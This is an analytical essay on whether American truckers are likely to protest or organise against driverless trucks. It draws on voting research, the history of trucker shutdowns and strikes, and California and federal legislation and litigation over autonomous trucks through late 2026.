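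People may also become angry with politics in general instead of asking for a particular law. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United States, Britain, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works. About a quarter of workers valued their job mainly for the pay. The link between expecting AI to harm jobs in their industry and believing that politics is "rigged" was stronger among the rest, who cared more about purpose, company or status. The survey can't show which belief came first. But many truckers value their independence, so an offer of money might not be enough to win them over.

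### What the voting studies show

Automation may affect how workers vote even if they never mention it in a survey. Wu cites Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), who found that exposure to industrial robots helped Donald Trump in the 2016 election, and Im and colleagues (2019), who found that the threat of automation increased support for radical-right parties in 11 West European countries.

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig found a similar pattern in western Europe with a more careful measure of exposure to robots. They estimated which jobs people with each person's background would probably have held before the robots arrived, because someone who lost a factory job to a robot may now work in a shop and would look safe if judged by their current job.

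*Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US* (Chugunova, Keller and Samila, 2023) found that turnout in federal elections from 2000 to 2016 fell in counties more exposed to industrial robots but not in those more exposed to imports, although both had lost a similar amount of income. An earlier draft estimated that turnout in presidential elections fell by 0.64 percentage points for each additional robot per thousand workers. A survey experiment suggested that robots and imports affected turnout differently because people thought the government could do more about trade than about automation.

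These results are compatible, because automation could push some people towards the radical right and lead others not to vote. Neither group has to know that a machine caused their problems. In 2016, Clinton's campaign website mentioned automation only six times, and Trump's senior advisers denied that it had much to do with the decline of manufacturing. So people who voted for Trump in places with many robots were not voting to restrict robots.

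The studies are a poor guide to how truckers will vote. They measure the effects of industrial robots that had already reduced jobs and wages, while driverless trucks have barely begun to replace drivers. Factory workers also live close together, so a change in their votes can show up in local results. In the imaginary county, the 160 long-haul drivers are only 2 percent of the workforce, so a study of county votes would probably miss the change even if all of them switched sides.

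The research suggests that people can be discontented without protesting much. If driverless trucks reduce truckers' incomes in the 2030s, the political effect could appear first as lower turnout or as votes for a candidate who talks about other issues.

### What drivers and the public think

Truckers don't seem to share the public's general liking for technology. Orii and colleagues (2021) analysed discussions of automation on r/Truckers, an online forum for drivers, and found that fewer than 1 percent of comments were positive.

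The other 99 percent of comments were not necessarily hostile. Some might be neutral, or might dismiss driverless trucks as a fantasy, and a driver who thinks they will never work has no reason to campaign against them. People who post on a forum may also be angrier than those who don't. And the comments are at least five years old, so they predate paid driverless service. Still, so few comments were positive that enthusiasm among drivers must have been rare.

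Transport workers also seem to take the threat seriously. In the survey of about 4,300 American workers behind the experiment on joining a union, people in transportation and material moving put their chance of losing work to automation within ten years at nearly one half, compared with less than a quarter among education and social-service workers. The transport group includes warehouse workers and bus drivers, so the figure for truckers could be different. Still, the answers give little support to the idea that drivers are quiet because they feel safe.

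Polls of the public mostly ask about AI in general. In a 2026 poll reported in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, but it had risen faster than any other issue over the previous year. Nearly four in five respondents were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing jobs to AI.

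In March 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, found that 57 percent of 6,594 people thought AI was advancing too fast, while 26 percent thought the pace was right. But 44 percent were optimistic about AI's future and 41 percent were pessimistic.

ITIF, a technology policy think tank, criticises the firm's wording in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). One question made people choose between helping workers at the expense of technology companies' profits and helping the companies even if they eliminated jobs. The objection is fair, since a government could support both workers and companies, but it doesn't apply to the question about pace, which asked whether AI was moving too fast, too slowly or at the right speed.

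None of these answers shows how people feel about 80,000-pound driverless trucks. When Pew asked Americans about driverless freight trucks in 2017, most said they wouldn't feel safe sharing the road with one. That was long before the first paid driverless trips, and a good safety record could have changed some minds since. Still, the result suggests that drivers would find more allies by talking about safety than about their jobs.

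### The campaign over immigrant drivers' licences

Unlike slow automation, the campaign against immigrant drivers has a visible group of competitors to blame, a remedy that takes one sentence to explain, and a government that already wanted to act. It also has a named victim in Dalilah's Law, a bill before Congress that is named after a five-year-old girl injured in a truck accident and could ban non-domiciled licences altogether.

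OOIDA, the owner-operators' association, supported both the stricter English-language checks and the limits on non-domiciled licences. The American Trucking Associations also supported the English checks. Phenomenal World reports that most of the industry welcomed the crackdown because it seemed part of a long-overdue effort to remove unsafe companies.

Cheap competition is part of the complaint. One carrier in a television investigation had found a way to reset the electronic logs used to limit driving time, so its drivers could work 18-hour shifts. An owner-operator who obeys the rules can't match the price of a company that breaks them. But a driver's immigration status doesn't show whether the driver is safe or the employer is honest, and FMCSA admits that it doesn't have enough evidence to link non-domiciled licences with a higher crash risk.

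#### Whether drivers chose the wrong target

In 2026, at least, the licence and English rules are taking far more drivers off the road than driverless trucks are replacing. It would therefore be mostly wrong to conclude from the research on misplaced blame that truckers are attacking immigrants for a problem that machines cause.

A driver who wanted higher pay soon therefore had a practical reason to support the crackdown. Fewer competitors should mean better freight rates, and rates did rise in 2026. In Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment, by contrast, import limits would not have stopped the factory from bringing in new machines. Some drivers may well support the crackdown out of hostility to immigrants, but they also have an economic reason to support it.

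The comparison could change by 2035. If the Steer Group's forecast is right, driverless trucks will then be doing the work of more drivers than the two rules remove, at least on J.B. Hunt's lower estimate. Drivers who had spent those years campaigning about licences would have succeeded against the smaller threat to their work. They might also have made driverless trucks harder to oppose, since higher wages give carriers more reason to buy them.

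#### Whether one campaign displaced the other

Both issues became urgent in the same spring, when the president issued the executive order on English and Aurora began driverless service. The licence rules followed within a year. No federal law requires a human driver in a heavy truck.

That contrast reflects the government's priorities more than the truckers' efforts. The administration was restricting immigration in many industries and would probably have acted on licences without much pressure from drivers. Nobody appears to have counted how much time or money each truckers' group has spent on the two issues, so there is no good measure of which mattered more to them.

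Organisations seem to have kept opposing driverless trucks alongside the licence campaign after the spring of 2025. The Teamsters, for example, were still challenging California's testing rules in 2026. The licence campaign more plausibly drew individual drivers' attention away from driverless trucks, because immigrant competitors were already on the road in large numbers and driverless trucks weren't. No survey has tested this.

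The licence campaign may also have allied drivers' groups with organisations they might have to oppose in a fight over automation. OOIDA and the American Trucking Associations could both support English checks, but many of the association's members would like to buy driverless trucks. The Transportation Department enforces the licence rules and also wants to make it easier to put autonomous vehicles on the road. A drivers' group that relies on the department to enforce those rules has some reason to be careful about criticising it over automation, though there is no direct evidence that any group has held back.

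## What has made truckers stop work before

Truckers have parked their trucks and blocked highways many times, though most of those who did had no union. They usually did it over fuel prices or a government rule that cost all of them money within weeks. Driverless trucks haven't yet had that effect, and nobody appears to have reported a strike, blockade or act of vandalism against them by early December 2026.

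### Andrew Yang's forecast

Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who sought the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, expected far more trouble. In Carnegie Council's *The Case for Universal Basic Income, with Andrew Yang* (2018), he imagined a badly managed transition in which "the ex-truckers riot in large numbers and block highways with their trucks". In MIT Technology Review's *Universal income vs. the robots* (2018), he said automated trucking could "potentially cause riots and mass strife" and that experts thought the technology was five to ten years away.

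Yang was right about the date, since Aurora's service began seven years later. There have been no riots, but his forecast hasn't really been tested. He was thinking of a country that had automated a large part of 3.5 million driving jobs, and in the first half of 2026 Aurora's fleet did the work of about five drivers.

People have attacked robotaxis, though mostly for reasons other than jobs. In June 2025, protesters against immigration raids in Los Angeles damaged at least six cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, as Mathews (2025) reported in *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests*. A case in Denver may have more to do with jobs. Police there think one man has thrown eggs at Waymo's cars about 30 times since September 2026, according to Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. He also traps the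 cars with traffic cones. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, reports that his Toyota is registered to a company that provides cars for Lyft drivers. He may be a driver who has lost fares, but nobody knows his motive.

Robotaxis are easy to attack because they stop at red lights on busy streets. Driverless trucks are harder to attack because they spend most of their time at highway speed, so the lack of attacks on them is weak evidence that truckers accept them. Organised opponents have gone to court instead. For example, the Teamsters are suing California's motor vehicle department over its testing rules, as Lockridge reported in August.

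### The fuel shutdowns of the 1970s

On the night of December 3, 1973, J. W. Edwards, who hauled meat from the Midwest to New York, ran out of fuel on Interstate 80 in Pennsylvania. He stopped his truck in the road and complained to other truckers over CB radio. Within an hour, according to Williams's *When Truckers Shut Down America to Protest Oil Prices* (2019), hundreds of trucks had stopped too, and the jam stretched 12 miles in both directions. The next day, drivers were protesting in more than ten states.

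Arab states had halted oil shipments to the United States that autumn. Diesel rose from 27 cents a gallon to 45, according to Heavy Duty Trucking, and owner-operators complained that truck stops sold them 50 gallons or less at a time. At five miles a gallon, 50 gallons would last about 250 miles. The government was also planning a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, which meant fewer paid miles in a day. Harris (1974), writing in Rolling Stone, put the loss of revenue from the limit at up to 25 percent.

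The December blockades lasted three days and won only promises. *Mike Parkhurst*, a 1974 Harvard Crimson profile, says that nobody knew who was running the shutdowns and that no committee presented demands. Truckers then formed dozens of associations, including OOIDA, and on January 31, 1974, they began a coordinated national shutdown. A week later, federal officials agreed to let owner-operators add a temporary 6 percent fuel surcharge to their freight charges and guaranteed truck stops more fuel, but the speed limit stayed in place. Most drivers were back at work by February 11.

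The shutdowns caused about 100,000 layoffs in other industries and several deaths. Some strikers slashed tyres, shot at trucks and dropped bricks from overpasses to keep other drivers off the road. This violence countered the problem Olson described, in which each person leaves the effort to others. A driver who kept working risked losing a truck or being killed, so joining the shutdown could be safer.

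Diesel prices jumped again in 1979, from 60 to 90 cents a gallon, according to Land Line's *2022 and the echoes of 1973*. Truckers shut down again and won another temporary surcharge. Longton, writing in Overdrive, points out that this was possible only because the government still regulated trucking and could order every shipper to pay more. A year later Congress gave up most of that power, and truckers have had nobody to ask for the same remedy since.

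### American protests that failed

In 1983 the Independent Truckers Association called a strike from January 31 because Congress had just raised the fuel tax by 5 cents a gallon and increased fees on heavy trucks. A 5-cent increase costs a trucker about $1,000 a year at the fuel use assumed in Snopes' *Truckers’ Strike*. The association's leader, Mike Parkhurst, had campaigned for deregulation. It represented 30,000 of more than 100,000 independent truckers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Truck drivers due to go on strike today*.

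The association claimed that 50,000 to 60,000 drivers had joined. By the third day there were reports of violence in 30 states and one death, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Truckers advised to travel together to avoid violence* (1983). The strike left the taxes in place. It ended after 11 days with a page-long "Expression of Concern" signed by some 35 members of Congress, as Time's *ITA's Parkhurst packs it in* reported.

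The 2017 protests against electronic logging devices were much smaller. Congress had ordered the devices in 2012, and the deadline for most trucks was December 18, 2017. Drivers held rallies in Washington that October and around the country in December, but they never seriously disrupted freight. The rule took effect on time. Inspectors didn't start ordering violators off the road until April 2018, but they had announced that delay before the rallies.

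The electronic logging device mandate is probably the closest precedent for driverless trucks. Drivers knew about the devices for years, many large carriers already used them, and the American Trucking Associations supported the rule. Owner-operators objected most strongly, but drivers' incomes didn't all fall in the same week.

#### The shutdown of October 2026

The most recent American attempt failed even though drivers had lost a lot of money. Diesel averaged about $6.38 a gallon in late September 2026, compared with $3.70 a year earlier. The price had fallen in only two of the weeks since the Iran war began in late February (Guthrie, 2026, *Diesel prices take a dip*). Dumitru Malai, an owner-operator from Pennsylvania, was paying about a dollar a mile for fuel, which would have been about 58 cents at the previous year's price. Over 100,000 miles, the difference is $42,000, more than half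 of what the average ATBS client earned in 2025, though fuel surcharges would cover some of it.

On September 15 someone posted an Instagram video telling drivers to park on October 1 and stay parked until prices came down. People then claimed online that 50,000 truckers had signed up, but nobody produced evidence, and the man credited with starting the movement told Overdrive he didn't think it would happen. Only a few drivers parked, Grace L. (2026) reported in *Trucker Strike Update*, and most drivers who spoke to reporters said they couldn't afford to lose a day.

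James Richardson, an independent trucker from Texas, said he would gladly park for a week if even 10 percent of independents joined him. He was willing to strike but had no reason to think enough people would join, which is a different obstacle from Olson's, where people hope to benefit while others do the work. Drivers in 1973 could see hundreds of stopped trucks ahead of them, but in 2026 they had only a number on social media that they couldn't check.

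An association could have counted supporters and assured drivers that others would stop work too, but Lewie Pugh, vice president of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), said antitrust law prevented the group from organising a strike. During an earlier rise in diesel prices, OOIDA had also argued that a strike without majority support would show weakness, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

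Many trucks had stopped that spring without any protest. Nearly 18 percent of 543 carriers surveyed in March had taken trucks off the road because of fuel costs, according to CCJ's *Trucking costs climb even as freight volumes fall. Ceasefire relief ahead?* (2026). Malai parked for the same reason. This is Hirschman's exit again, with each business dropping unprofitable loads on its own. Politicians still responded to fuel prices. Georgia suspended its fuel taxes, which took 37 cents off a gallon of diesel, and President Trump was reportedly considering a ban on diesel exports.

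### Protests in other countries

Brazil's truckers showed in 2018 how much self-employed drivers can achieve. Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, had begun changing its fuel prices as often as daily to follow the world market, and diesel had become much more expensive. On May 21, drivers started blocking highways, many of them organising through WhatsApp groups. Hundreds of thousands took part over about ten days. Airports ran out of fuel and supermarkets ran short of fresh food.

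President Michel Temer cut the price of diesel by 0.46 reais a litre for 60 days and introduced minimum freight rates. The head of Petrobras resigned. The drivers had no national contract and no single leader, but the government controlled Petrobras, which set the diesel price, and could lower that price within days.

A smaller fuel protest in Ontario had a similar result. In October 2000 the provincial government approved a deal that gave independent truckers an extra 14 to 30 cents a mile in surcharges, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Deal Ends Trucker Strike in Canada* (2000). The National Truckers Association, which called off the protests, had only 2,000 members in the province.

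South Korean truckers struck twice in 2022 over minimum freight rates that were due to expire at the end of the year. Their union had about 25,000 members, a small minority of the country's truckers, but many of them hauled shipping containers and cement, so they could quickly disrupt ports and building sites. The first strike lasted eight days in June and ended when the government agreed to keep the minimum rates and discuss their future.

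The dispute wasn't settled, and the union struck again on November 24. This time the government ordered cement drivers back to work, then steel and petrochemical drivers, and those who refused risked prison. After 16 days, union members voted to end the strike, and the minimum rates expired. Parliament restored them in 2025, under a new government.

Canada's 2022 convoy began as a protest against a rule requiring truckers entering the country to be vaccinated against Covid-19 or quarantine. Hundreds of trucks and other vehicles reached Ottawa at the end of January and blocked the city centre for about three weeks. Other protesters closed the Ambassador Bridge between Windsor and Detroit for nearly a week, and some car factories cut production. The government invoked emergency powers, and police cleared the streets. The vaccination rule for truckers stayed in force until October.

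Most Canadian truckers were already vaccinated, and the main trucking association opposed the convoy. Many of the protesters weren't truckers, and by the time they reached Ottawa they were demanding an end to pandemic restrictions in general. The convoy is therefore better evidence of how disruptive a few hundred trucks can be than of what most truckers want.

In October 2026 Mexican truckers blocked highways in 19 states for just over a day to protest robbery, extortion and killings on the roads. The blockades ended when trucking associations agreed to talks with the government, according to World Socialist Web Site's *After Mexican truckers launch national strike, trucking associations end stoppage* (2026), a partisan account hostile to the deal.

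### What the protests had in common

The table compares the main cases on five conditions that seem likely to help a protest. The scores are rough judgements.

| Protest | Sudden | Hit everyone at once | Clear decision-maker | Demand easy to grant | Stopped freight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fuel, 1973–74 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Surcharge and more fuel |
| US taxes, 1983 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Taxes stayed |
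| US logging devices, 2017 | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Rule took effect |
| Brazil, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cheaper diesel and minimum rates |
| Canada, 2022 | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Rule stayed for months |
| South Korea, June 2022 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Minimum rates kept for a time |
| South Korea, November 2022 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Minimum rates expired |
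| US fuel, October 2026 | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | No national shutdown |
| **Driverless trucks so far** | **No** | **No** | **Partly** | **Partly** | **Not tried** | |

The five conditions are a better guide to when drivers will act together than to whether they will win. The clearest victories, in 1974 and 2018, met all five. But South Korea's two strikes had identical scores and opposite results, because the government made concessions in June and refused to in November. Mexico's truckers stopped work over crime that had gone on for years, so a sudden loss isn't essential. The condition of stopping freight is also partly a measure of how well a protest went.

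Driverless trucks barely meet either of the two conditions that would get drivers to act in the same week. Carriers introduce them one route at a time, and a driver in Ohio loses nothing when a carrier automates a run from Dallas to Houston.

It's also less clear whom to pressure, because Congress, state legislatures, regulators and individual carriers all make some of the decisions. No single official can require a human in every cab as quickly as Temer cut the price of diesel. The Teamsters want a national rule of this kind, and Aurora's chief executive has rejected the idea, according to Axios' *CEO of self-driving truck company rejects Teamsters demand for human operators* (2025).

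Some events could change the scores quickly. If a big less-than-truckload carrier automated all its overnight runs in one month, hundreds of drivers who know each other would lose their routes at once. A federal law overriding state limits on driverless trucks would give drivers everywhere a date and a named opponent. A serious crash might also bring the public into the opposition. Each of these would resemble 1973 more than the slow spread of driverless trucks across Texas does, though none would guarantee a strike.

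### What dockworkers won

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts already have a contract that limits automation. About 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas on October 1, 2024. They went back three days later, after employers offered a raise of about 62 percent over six years. The two sides postponed the dispute over automation and settled it in January 2025, a week before a second strike could have begun.

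The contract, which runs until September 2030, bans fully automated equipment. It lets ports bring in partly automated cranes but guarantees jobs for union members alongside them. The union also had help from Donald Trump, who publicly sided with it on automation in December 2024, before he returned to office.

The dockworkers' main advantage was that cargo had few other ways into the country. Their ports handle roughly half of the country's container imports, and container ships can unload only at ports equipped for them. Importers could send some cargo through the West Coast, but that takes time and costs more, and the dockworkers there belong to another union that could refuse to handle the diverted cargo. When a trucking company's drivers strike, by contrast, its customers can call a broker and get another truck the same day.

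The union also represents nearly all the dockworkers at these ports, and the employers bargain together over a master contract, so no port on that coast can gain an advantage over its neighbours by ignoring the limits on automation. But a trucking company that accepted similar limits could lose freight to rivals that hadn't.

But a national contract isn't enough to make a strike disruptive. In 1994 the Teamsters struck all the carriers covered by their national contract, and the Los Angeles Times reported that "the public hardly noticed", according to Phenomenal World. Most of those carriers were less-than-truckload companies, and by then full truckloads made up much more of the freight. The dockworkers also had a national contract, but it covered places that importers couldn't easily avoid.

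### How driverless trucks weaken a strike

A strike by human drivers stops less freight once some trucks don't need them. The table covers a strike by half of all long-haul drivers, which would be an extraordinary turnout, while driverless trucks keep running. It is based on the earlier estimate of 425,000 drivers' worth of long-haul work, with no growth in the total.

| Driverless trucks in service | Share of long-haul work they do | Share of freight stopped |
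|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (Aurora's plan for 2027) | 0.5% | 50% |
| 30,000 (Aurora's goal for 2030) | 14% | 43% |
| 170,000 (Steer's forecast for 2035) | 78% | 11% |

By this measure, drivers would keep most of their power until at least 2030, even if Aurora met its targets. Their power would probably decline sooner, because carriers would put the most urgent loads, such as medicines and parts for car factories, on the driverless trucks, and a strike would delay the less urgent freight. Local drivers and hub workers could restore some of that power by striking too, since trailers would then pile up at the transfer hubs, but their own jobs would depend on the driverless trucks.

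A strike could also persuade carriers to buy more driverless trucks. In an invented example, a parked truck costs its owner $500 a day in lost profit, so a ten-day strike costs $5,000. At Aurora's planned price, a carrier would save about $15,000 a year in driving costs on a truck that runs 100,000 miles. If the carrier expected a ten-day strike every year, the benefit of switching would rise by a third, to about $20,000 a year. If it expected one every ten years, the benefit would rise by only $500 a year, which is too little to change many decisions. Regular strikes would speed up automation more than a single large one, unless the large one made a carrier lose its best customers.

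Production is currently too slow for carriers to buy many more driverless trucks, but buying them should get easier. Aurora plans to offer its hardware as a service by the end of 2027, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora News Updates* (2026). That could reduce carriers' upfront costs.

The best time for drivers to strike against driverless trucks would therefore be in the next year or two, while carriers still depend almost completely on human drivers and can't easily replace them. But a driver who parked for a week in 2027 would lose a week's income over trucks that had probably cost them nothing so far. In October 2026, most owner-operators wouldn't give up even a day's work over a fuel bill that was already costing them hundreds of dollars a week.

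## What opponents have won and lost in law

Truckers haven't gone on strike over driverless trucks, but their largest union has fought the trucks in legislatures and in court. Its best results came in California, where lawmakers voted twice to require a human in every heavy self-driving truck. The governor vetoed both bills, and in 2026 the state began allowing tests on its roads. Opponents have won very little in the states where the trucks already run, and Congress will probably return in 2027 to a bill that could weaken state restrictions.

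### Two bills and two vetoes

For about a decade, California didn't allow self-driving vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more on public roads, even for tests. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) set the limit because heavier vehicles do more damage in a crash, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. In January 2023, the DMV held a workshop on whether to lift the limit, after years of lobbying for the change.

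That month Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, a Democratic member of the state Assembly, introduced AB 316, a bill sponsored by the Teamsters to require a human safety driver in heavy self-driving trucks for at least five years. Lindsay Dougherty, a regional vice president of the union, expected the rest of the country to follow California. "If we lose this, we're never getting them back," she said in *The future of the $900-billion U.S. trucking industry could be decided in California* (Los Angeles Times, 2023).

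The California DMV already banned driverless trucks from the road, so the bill would have had no immediate effect. Its purpose was to stop the DMV from lifting the ban by itself. More than 90 percent of the state's lawmakers voted for the bill, according to the Teamsters (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2023, arguing that the state already had enough power to regulate the trucks and that the bill was "not needed at this time". Technology companies and chambers of commerce had opposed the bill, while highway safety advocates had joined the union in supporting it (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV*, 2023).

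Lawmakers passed a nearly identical bill, AB 2286, in August 2024. The DMV published draft rules for driverless trucks the next day, which the Teamsters (2024) took as a sign of whose side the governor was on. Newsom vetoed that bill too. In his veto message, posted on the California Air Resources Board's website, he added the argument that 35 jurisdictions, including Texas and Arizona, had authorised tests of heavy autonomous vehicles, and that California was the only state that actively prohibited them. Permission to test isn't permission to haul freight with an empty cab, so the figure makes California look more isolated than it was.

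The legislature could have overridden either veto with two-thirds of the votes in each house, well below the 90 percent that the Teamsters reported. But California lawmakers haven't overridden a governor in more than 40 years. Many members were willing to vote for a bill that a powerful union wanted, but not to defy a governor of their own party for it. Aguiar-Curry tried again with AB 33, which dealt with driverless deliveries, but the bill hadn't become law by the time the DMV finished its rules.

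### The 2026 rules and the lawsuit

The rules the DMV adopted on April 28, 2026, open California to testing and commercial service in stages. A company must first test with a safety driver, then without one, and complete 500,000 miles in each phase, according to Safety+Health's *New California DMV regs permit large driverless trucks*. Ten trucks each driving 100,000 miles a year would take six months to finish a phase. Aurora's driverless trucks had covered 440,000 miles in total by June, less than one phase requires.

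Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits in August (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, called the rules "a major unlock for freight innovation" (Lockridge). Even if tests go well, regular driverless freight in California looks unlikely before the second half of 2027.

The Teamsters had sued the DMV a few days before the permits came out. Their main legal claim is about procedure. California requires a detailed economic study of any regulation with costs or benefits above $50 million in its first year. The DMV put the cost at $5.8 million and skipped the study. The union's complaint gives very different figures, which Riquelmy reports in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*.

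| | Economic impact |
|---|---|
| DMV's estimate | $5.8 million |
| Threshold for a full study | $50 million |
| Teamsters' estimate, direct costs | $288 million |
| Teamsters' estimate, with indirect costs | $576 million |

The union's figures count what developers would spend in California on trucks, buildings, test drivers and technicians. They may be too high, since Aurora expected to use about $250 million on all its operations in the last quarter of 2026. Even if they are, the union only has to show that spending would pass $50 million, and a few companies opening terminals could spend that much.

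The Teamsters also object to the DMV's position that the rules would eliminate no jobs. Press reports differ on how many jobs are at risk because the union named two groups. It wrote in its petition that driverless trucks could eventually eliminate the jobs of more than 200,000 employees who drive semi-trucks in California. A "similarly large number" of self-employed people who drive vehicles between 10,001 and 25,999 pounds could also be affected, according to TopMark Funding's *Teamsters Sues California DMV Over Autonomous Trucking Rules*. Engadget's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* adds the two groups to get 400,000 or more.

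Even 200,000 is far more jobs than today's technology threatens. The National Academies estimate that the whole country has only about 425,000 long-haul drivers, so the union must be counting many local drivers too. Most of the smaller vehicles in the second group are also used for local work.

The union wants a judge in Alameda County to set the rules aside and stop the DMV from enforcing them. No news outlet appears to have reported a ruling by early December 2026. A win for the union would delay the trucks without banning them, because the DMV could do the study and adopt the same rules again.

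The election of a new governor may matter more. Xavier Becerra promised to reverse the truck rules if elected, according to the Teamsters (2026), and he won in November. He made few policy commitments in his campaign, according to LAist's *Xavier Becerra is California's next governor* (2026), so a promise this specific will be hard to drop quietly. When he takes office in January 2027, he could tell the DMV to start writing new rules, but the last set took more than three years from the first workshop. Signing a human-operator bill would be quicker, and the legislature has already passed two.

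### Why developers began in Texas and Arizona

Texas passed a law in 2017 that allowed vehicles to drive themselves with nobody on board and stopped cities from making their own rules. Arizona's governor had invited companies to test there two years earlier. Developers therefore built their terminals and found their first customers in the South-west while California was still debating. Texas now requires state authorisation for commercial driverless service, but it doesn't require a human in the cab.

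The Teamsters have backed human-operator bills in other states, including Texas and Massachusetts, with less success than in California. In Kentucky, where the politics were the reverse of California's, the governor vetoed a bill to legalise driverless vehicles in 2024, but the legislature overrode him. The law still required a human in the heaviest trucks until the middle of 2026.

Starting in permissive states helps developers expand into others. Every trip in Texas adds to a safety record that they can show regulators elsewhere, and every customer there has a reason to lobby for longer routes. In his second veto, for example, Newsom could present California's ban as the exception that needed defending because other states had already authorised tests.

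The ban still hindered developers. Aurora's longest route ends in Phoenix. Before the rule change in April, a load from Fort Worth to Los Angeles would have needed a human driver for about the last 225 miles, from the Arizona border. California's ports also generate much of the freight that developers want to carry. But Aurora had no driverless trucks in paid service anywhere until spring 2025, so for most of the time the ban was in force, it delayed tests rather than commercial service.

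### What Washington has changed

For several years, the federal rule that came closest to requiring a human in the cab was one about roadside warning triangles. When a truck stops on a highway, somebody has to put warning devices on the road behind it, which a truck with no one aboard can't do. In 2023 developers asked FMCSA, the truck-safety regulator, to let them use flashing beacons on the cab instead. FMCSA refused in December 2024. One developer, Aurora, sued, and in October 2025, under a new administration, FMCSA granted a temporary waiver.

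The Transportation Department went further in its public support for automated vehicles in September 2026, when Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a new strategy for them (Guthrie 2026, *US DOT says automated vehicles will be built 'at the speed of Trump'*). A strategy can guide the department's own rules but can't cancel a state law.

In July 2025, Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican (not Benjamin Fong, the writer on trucking), proposed a bill to override state laws that require a human occupant. The stated purpose of U.S. Congress' *AMERICA DRIVES Act* (2025) was to "clarify the preemption" (overriding by federal law) of those state laws. The bill would have let trucks with Level 4 automation operate in interstate commerce without a driver on board or at a remote desk, according to FreightWaves' *Fong bill*. A human-operator law like California's two vetoed bills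 would then have had little effect on trucks crossing state lines.

In May 2026 the House transportation committee put parts of Fong's proposal into the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion transport bill. The bill would make the beacons permanently legal. Manufacturers would certify that their trucks were at least as safe as human-driven ones and support that claim with a safety case. They would also take on a driver's legal duties while the system was driving.

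The committee's version of preemption is much weaker than Fong's. It extends an existing power to autonomous trucks, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *The BUILD America 250 Act*. FMCSA can already override a state truck-safety rule that is stricter than the federal one if the state rule also has no safety benefit, is incompatible with the federal rule, or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. But FMCSA has to hold a proceeding on each state rule, and it has rarely done so.

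If California passed a human-operator law in 2027 and Congress passed the BUILD Act, California's law would stand until FMCSA ruled against it. The state could then challenge the ruling in court. FMCSA used this power in 2018 against California's meal and rest break rules for truckers, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision. But the judges deferred to the agency's reading of the statute under a doctrine the Supreme Court has since abandoned, so a court reviewing a decision on driverless trucks would have to interpret the law for itself.

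Lawyers disagree about how much the bill would change. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes a meaningful move away from the patchwork of state rules, while Sidley expects states to keep considerable leeway. Sidley's view is more convincing while FMCSA uses the power so rarely, but an administration that wanted driverless trucks everywhere could start using it often.

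#### Where the bill stands after the elections

Only the committee has approved the bill, despite the title of Peters and colleagues' summary. *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026) reports that the full House never voted on it and was unlikely to do so in the fewer than 20 working days left before the new Congress. Bills that haven't become law when a Congress ends must be reintroduced in the next one.

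Democrats won the House in November, but that may not help opponents of driverless trucks. Only one member of each party voted against the bill in committee. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to take over as chair, told Politico that he wouldn't start from scratch because there wasn't time (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). The driverless-truck provisions therefore have a good chance of returning in 2027.

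The campaign to drop the bill comes mainly from groups that want more money for public transport and less for new highways. Some also object to the bill's rules on autonomous vehicles. If the campaign succeeds, truckers will have gained time from a dispute that is mostly about transport spending.

### Who lobbies, and what they get

Public filings don't show how much each side has spent lobbying on driverless trucks. Federal law requires organisations to disclose their total lobbying spending and the issues they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each issue. The Teamsters' total also covers pensions and parcel delivery, and the American Trucking Associations' total also covers taxes and drivers' licences. A developer's total is closer to its spending on driverless trucks, because most of its lobbying of Congress concerns autonomous vehicles. Comparing the totals would therefore exaggerate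 what the union and the carriers spend on this issue relative to developers.

Aurora, Kodiak and the developers' trade group, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (AVIA), supported Rep. Vince Fong's provisions in the BUILD Act, according to his office. They got the beacons and a national safety standard that companies themselves certify they meet, but not the sweeping preemption in Fong's first bill.

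Workers won several smaller concessions in the bill. It would require a human on board trucks carrying hazardous materials and vehicles that mainly carry children. Remote staff who drive or assist the trucks would have to work in the United States and hold a commercial licence. Labour organisations would have seats on an 18-member committee that advises on later rules. The hazardous-materials rule would protect some long-haul jobs directly, and the licence rule could give a few drivers a way into remote work. Neither rule would slow the use of driverless trucks for ordinary freight, such as a load from Dallas to Phoenix.

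Large carriers can buy driverless trucks, while small ones may lose freight to them. But some smaller firms also like the idea. Hall, who owns a trucking company at the Port of Oakland, told ABC7 in *California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback* that a carrier's biggest problem is usually finding drivers, keeping them and keeping them out of accidents.

### Why the argument is mostly about safety

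The Teamsters said their lawsuit was meant to protect the public from "driverless truck dangers", but its main legal claim concerns an economic study. Peter Finn, who co-chairs the union in California, pointed to problems with Waymo's robotaxis and warned that trucks are up to 16 times heavier and travel at highway speeds.

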